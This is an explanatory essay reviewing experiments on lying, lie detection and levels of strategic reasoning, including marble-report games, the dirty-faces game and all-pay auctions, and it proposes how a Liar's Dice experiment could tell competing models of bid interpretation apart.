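Searches found no controlled laboratory experiment on people playing Liar's Dice. The closest evidence comes from the volunteers who worked out how to beat Boros and Kallós's Perudo programs and the seven experts who played Liar's Poker against Dewey and colleagues' program, Solly. Both groups were small, and the researchers were mainly testing their programs. The experts also played with only three or five digits each, whereas players get eight under the official rules, which come from the investment bank Salomon Brothers.

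Psychologists and economists have tested some Liar's Dice skills separately. In their experiments, people lie about a hidden draw, judge other players' reports, or use someone else's actions to work out what they can't see.

### Reporting a hidden draw

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, had 212 students play a game with one claim and one answer. Both players see a box of red and blue marbles. The sender secretly draws ten and reports how many are red, and the receiver accepts or rejects the report. If the receiver accepts, the sender scores one point for each marble reported as red, and the receiver scores one for each of the rest. If the receiver rejects a lie, the receiver gains five points and the sender loses five. If the receiver rejects a true report, the receiver scores five points less than they would have by accepting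 it.

The players' goal was to win by as many points as possible. If the report is r red marbles, accepting it gives the receiver a lead of 10 − 2r. Rejecting it gives a lead of 10 if it is false and 5 − 2r if it is true. The receiver should therefore reject when the chance of a lie is above

5 / (5 + 2r)

This is 56% for a report of two red marbles, 33% for five and 20% for ten. A large report is less likely to be true in most boxes, and less suspicion is enough to justify rejecting it.

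The game is simpler than Liar's Dice because the receiver has no marbles of her own to count and can let a claim pass without raising it. Rejecting a report also tests the sender's honesty, which a challenge in Liar's Dice doesn't.

Each student played 100 rounds against a computer, believing it was another person, and switched roles every round. After the practice rounds, they saw only the running scores, and only every fifth round, so they had little chance to learn how the computer played.

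Oey and colleagues compared the students with a recursive model, in which the sender predicts which reports a receiver will reject and the receiver predicts how a sender will report each draw. They used a cognitive hierarchy to keep this reasoning from continuing forever. In the simplest alternative model, the sender thinks receivers reject reports at random and so always tells the biggest possible lie. In two others, senders dislike large lies and add only a little to the truth, and one of these also includes people who never lie. None of the alternatives predicts that lies will depend on the mix of marbles in the box.

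The students' lies did depend on the share of red marbles in the box. Among senders who scored for red and had drawn five red marbles, the average false report was 4.8 when the box was 20% red, 5.5 when it was half red and 6.3 when it was 80% red. They also lied less when the truth was already good for them, and each extra red marble they drew cut the odds of a lie by about a quarter. The 4.8 average is odd because reporting fewer than five would lose points. Oey and colleagues counted every false report as a lie, including slips, and took the averages from lines fitted to all the draws.

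For some students, they reversed the scoring so that the sender gained from blue marbles. Receivers who ignored the sender's motive would accept the likeliest number most readily under either scoring rule, but the students did not:

| Share of red in the box | Likeliest number of red | Most accepted report if the sender gains from red | Most accepted report if the sender gains from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
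| 20% | 2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 8 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

Changing the sender's motive moved the report that receivers accepted most often by 2.5 to 3 marbles. Changing the box from 20% to 80% red moved it by only about two, although the most likely draw rose by six. This comparison may understate how well the receivers judged reports. A sender who gains from red has no reason to report too few red marbles, so a receiver can trust a low report however unlikely it is. But the curves that Oey and colleagues fitted had to fall on both sides of a peak, even if receivers trusted every low report.

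An earlier study by the same researchers, *Designing good deception* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2019), compared people with a model given the computer's exact strategy. That model's predictions looked much like the recursive model's, so the first experiment, with 193 students, could not show whether people were reasoning about their opponent or had just learned its habits. In the second experiment, 71 students did not learn the results of each round, but they still adjusted to the proportion of red marbles in the box. They rejected half of all reports of about 5.2 red marbles when the box was 20% red, 7.3 when it was half red and 8.8 when it was 80% red.

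### Whose beliefs a liar uses

A liar might base lies on what he finds plausible, without thinking about the listener. Oey and Vul (2021), in *Lies are crafted to the audience*, give three reasons why this could be sensible: most people detect lies barely better than chance, reasoning about someone else's mind takes effort, and a liar seldom knows what a particular listener believes.

Their experiment, which the 2022 paper also reports, separated the sender's beliefs from the receiver's. The receiver saw only some of the marbles, through a window, while the sender saw both the window and the whole box. For example, 80% of the marbles in the window might be red, but only 20% of those in the whole box. If senders relied on their own beliefs, their lies would depend on the proportion of red marbles in the whole box.

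The 258 students' lies depended more on what the receiver saw through the window, which explained about 12% of the variation, than on what the sender saw, which explained 0.3%. The whole box had more effect on how often people lied, probably because it determined how many red marbles they drew and so how much they stood to gain.

Senders did not take the receiver's view perfectly. When Oey and Vul asked them what the receiver believed, their answers shifted towards the mix in the whole box. A similar error in Liar's Dice would make Ben think his bluff on fours is more obvious than it is, because he knows he has no fours.

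People may rely more on themselves when they judge other people's lies. In *Inferring truth from lies*, Oey and Vul (2022) had 131 students take turns as sender and judge. The sender drew 100 marbles and could click on them to change their colours before the judge saw them. The judge then estimated how many had really been red. In one condition, each change took one click. In the other, the first change took one click, the second took two and so on, so changing four marbles took ten clicks.

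Senders changed 7.4 marbles on average when lying was easy and 2.5 when it was laborious. Judges made bigger corrections when lying was easy, although their computer opponent lied by an average of five marbles in both conditions. They had used the effort lying required to work out what a sender would probably do.

Students who told bigger lies as senders also made bigger corrections as judges. After accounting for the conditions, differences in their own lying explained 32% of the remaining variation in their corrections. If Liar's Dice players do the same, honest beginners will believe too many bids at a table of bluffers, and habitual bluffers will doubt honest players too much. Lack of effort could explain part of the relationship, because a student who wasn't trying would click very little as a sender and type a number close to the report as a judge.

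Oey and colleagues conclude from the first two sets of experiments that people take at least two steps of reasoning in this kind of game, but they can't say how many more. The minimum of two depends on how level 0 is defined. A sender who thinks receivers simply reject improbable numbers would also keep his lies within the range they accept, and if such a receiver counts as level 0, the sender has taken only one step.

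### Learning from a player who waits

The dirty-faces game tests whether people can learn from what another player doesn't do. Ana and Ben can each see whether the other's face is dirty, but can't see their own. If at least one face is dirty, an announcement tells them so. In each period, both decide at the same time whether to wait or to claim that their own face is dirty, and the game ends when anyone claims. Players are rewarded for a correct claim and penalized for a false one. The payoffs shrink with each period and are set so that a pure guess isn't worthwhile.

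If Ana sees a clean face, she knows hers is dirty and should claim at once. If she sees a dirty face, she should wait. If Ben waits too, he must also have seen a dirty face, so she should claim in the second period.

This takes only two steps, but in Roberto Weber's 2001 experiment, the first on the game, half the participants failed to take them. The 2025 version of *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* cites later experiments in which people still failed even against perfectly rational robots, so doubts about the other player's reasoning can't explain all the failures.

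In the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, Ana has good reason to be unsure after Ben waits. Suppose each face is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and Ana is a level-2 player who thinks there is a 40% chance that Ben is at level 0 and a 60% chance that he is at level 1. At level 0 he waits half the time whatever he sees, and at level 1 he waits only if her face is dirty. After he waits once, she should be 80% sure that her face is dirty, and after he waits twice, 88% sure. In equilibrium, she would be certain after the first period.

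Lin tested this with two versions of the game. People played one version period by period, and in the other they chose a complete plan at the start, such as "claim in period three" or "never claim". Equilibrium predicts the same behaviour in both, because the same combinations of choices lead to the same payoffs.

As in the centipede game, the cognitive hierarchy predicts a difference because of how a level-0 player picks at random. With five periods there are six plans, and only one of them involves claiming immediately. A level-0 Ben who picks a plan at random therefore waits through the first period five times in six, instead of half the time. His waiting says less about Ana's face:

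| Ben has waited | Ana's belief that her face is dirty, period by period | Same belief when Ben has chosen a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 80% | 74% |
| Twice | 88% | 76% |

Players above level 1 who see a dirty face should therefore usually claim earlier when they play period by period. The prediction can reverse for claims in period two if payoffs shrink by less than 20% a period, because waiting then reduces the payoff only a little and Ana learns more from another period in the period-by-period version.

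Lin estimated the mix of levels from an earlier experiment and used it to choose payoffs for which the model predicted differences of various sizes between the two versions. People behaved significantly differently in the two versions, as the model predicted. The model also fitted the choices in both versions better than two rival models, one in which players predict each other correctly on average but make random errors, and one in which they infer too little from each other's moves. Lin found signs that players did both, but neither explained the difference between the versions as well as wrong beliefs about the other player did.

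This is good evidence that the format of a game can change how people reason. We can't infer from it how large the effect would be in Liar's Dice, because Lin chose the game and its payoffs to reveal the effect. Still, Liar's Dice players often see evidence like Ben's waiting. If Ana bids "four fives" and Ben raises, she can learn something about his dice from his decision not to challenge, unless he would have raised with any hand.

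### When level-k fails

Rasooly (2021), in *Going… going… wrong*, looked for auctions in which level-k and equilibrium predict very different bids. One was a two-player all-pay auction, where both players pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins the object. Each player privately learns what the object is worth to them, from 0 to 100 points, with every value equally likely.

Against a level-0 player who bids at random, raising a bid by one point increases the chance of winning by 1/101. That gain is worth less than a point even to someone who values the object at 100, so a level-1 player always bids zero. A level-2 player nearly always bids one and a level-3 player two. The equilibrium bid for a value v is roughly v²/200, which gives 12.5 points for a value of 50 and 50 points for a value of 100.

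In the other auction, only the winner paid, but each bid had a 50% chance of being cancelled. Level-1 players should again bid zero, because they would often win against a cancelled bid. Rasooly ran both auctions with 84 Oxford students, who first had to pass a quiz on the rules.

Bidders in Rasooly's auctions bid far more than level-k predicts. In the auction with cancellations, the average bid was 46% of the average value, compared with predictions of about 20% in equilibrium and almost zero for levels 1 to 3. Across both auctions, equilibrium predictions were typically off by 13 to 15 points and level-k predictions by 20 to 24, even though Rasooly matched each bid to whichever of the three levels fitted it best.

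In another test, some students could bid only in multiples of five. Each step above a rival's bid was then five points instead of one, so level-k predicts bids about five times as high. The average bid stayed at 46% of the average value in the auction with cancellations and rose from 45% to 50% in the all-pay auction.

Rasooly could improve the fit by allowing any number of levels, but the estimated levels were then typically between 30 and 35, which is further than almost anyone could reason. The students also played a game in which each of two people asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, with a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. Their levels in that game were almost unrelated to their levels in the auctions. When Rasooly asked them to explain their auction bids, they almost never described reasoning about what the other bidder expected.

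Rasooly tried versions of level-k with different anchors, mixtures of levels or risk aversion, and the main conclusions did not change. Equilibrium did not describe the students well either, since they bid more than twice as much as it predicted in one of the auctions. They may have used a rule of thumb, such as bidding about half of what the object was worth to them.

### When the number of steps changes

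A defender of level-k could reply that a person's level was never supposed to be fixed. Alaoui and Penta, who designed the version of the 11–20 game that Rasooly used, found that people took more steps when an extra step could earn them more and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. If so, the same student could reasonably show different levels in an auction and another game.

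This reply answers one of Rasooly's objections but makes the theory less useful to Ana. She can't infer Ben's level from how he plays other games, and it may change when the stakes rise. The reply also doesn't help with auctions where no plausible level fits. A firm prediction would require the theory to include a way of working out in advance how many steps a game will prompt.

It also matters whether a player takes few steps of reasoning because she can't take more or because she thinks the others won't. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) includes games that can distinguish between these two reasons. Participants, who were paid according to their results, chose numbers in several versions of Nagel's guessing game, with two or three players and a target of half or two-thirds of the average.

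With two players, the lower number is always closer to the target, so choosing zero can never lose. With three players, zero can lose if the others choose high numbers. Someone who picks zero with two players and a higher number with three probably understands the reasoning but doubts that the other players do. The paper's title states its conclusion that people expect language models to be rational and cooperative. A bluffer who expected that of a language model would probably misjudge it, since the models that played Solly took their opponents' bids as honest.

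### Bids heard and bids planned for

Wrong beliefs about other players are one possible reason people misread a bid. Another is that they neglect the connection between a bid and the bidder's dice. Players who do this are called "cursed". In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, players neglect the connection only for bids they are imagining.

In the earlier example, Ben opens with "three fours." An experimenter could let his opponent hear the bid before she answers, or have her write down her answer to every possible opening before Ben speaks. With the second method, she has to treat "three fours" as one of many bids he might make rather than one he has already made.

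| Model of Ana | Chance the bid is true, on hearing it | Chance the bid is true, when planning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | 58%, so she raises | 58%, so she raises |
| Original cursed equilibrium, χ = 0.5 | 39%, so she challenges | 39%, so she challenges |
| Sequential cursed equilibrium, full neglect of imagined bids | 58%, so she raises | 20%, so she challenges |

The 20% in the last row is Ana's prior, because she treats the imagined bid as unrelated to Ben's dice. The original model makes the same prediction in both columns for any χ.

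We can't tell from Lin's results which of these is right. The cursed model in that comparison is Fong and colleagues' cursed sequential equilibrium, whose name is easily confused with that of Cohen and Li's model. Players in Fong and colleagues' model learn too little from moves they have seen, a mistake that Cohen and Li's players avoid.

Cohen and Li's cursed rationalizability makes a looser prediction, because it doesn't assume that Ana knows how often the others make each move. If she neglects the link between "three fours" and Ben's dice, her estimate stays at 20% whether she expects that bid in one round out of five or one out of fifty. Her guess about frequencies matters more when she looks ahead. The earlier raise to "seven threes" is false 78% of the time, and Cleo challenges it only if she has no threes. If Ana guesses that Cleo challenges 20% of the time, she multiplies that by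 78% and puts her risk of losing a die to the challenge at 16%. A guess of 60% would give 47%.

An experimenter could test this by asking Ana for three estimates: the chance that "seven threes" is false, the chance that Cleo challenges it, and the chance that both happen. If Ana neglects the connection between the two events, her third estimate will be the product of the first two, even if those are wrong. If she understands the connection, her third estimate will be higher than that product.

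### What a Liar's Dice experiment could separate

In the simplest experiment, Ana would respond once to a single bid, either after hearing it or by planning an answer to every possible bid in advance. Sequential cursed equilibrium predicts more challenges when she plans. Equilibrium and the original cursed equilibrium predict no difference. The dynamic cognitive hierarchy also predicts no difference in this case, because a level-0 player who picks at random after each bid behaves just like one who picks at random from all the possible lists of answers.

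The cognitive hierarchy model predicts a difference only when a plan covers several of a player's own turns. An early challenge ends the round, so the rest of the plan no longer matters, just as with an early claim in the dirty-faces game. An experiment with both one-turn and several-turn rounds could therefore distinguish neglect of imagined bids from the effects of a random level-0 player.

Another version could replace Ben with a computer and show Ana a table of how often it makes each bid with each hand. Level-k players should then infer correctly, because they would no longer have to guess how their opponent reasons. Cursed players would still neglect the link between the bid and the dice. If people kept challenging "three fours" even with the table, the error would be in their inference, though some might find the arithmetic too hard. Asking them for the probability as well as the move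 would help to distinguish these two explanations.

Having people play both roles would test whether they assume others bluff as much as they do themselves. If so, frequent bluffers should also challenge often, and honest bidders should tend to believe. A level-k model with an honest level 0 also allows for players who bluff but still believe other people's claims, as level 1 does. Many such players would be hard to explain if people mostly judged others by themselves.

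To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the challenge rate from 50% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, such experiments would need about 170 independent answers in each format. Players who plan their responses give an answer to "three fours" in every round. But an occasional bluffer opens with that bid in only about one round in five, so researchers would need nearly 900 rounds to collect as many answers from players who had actually heard it.
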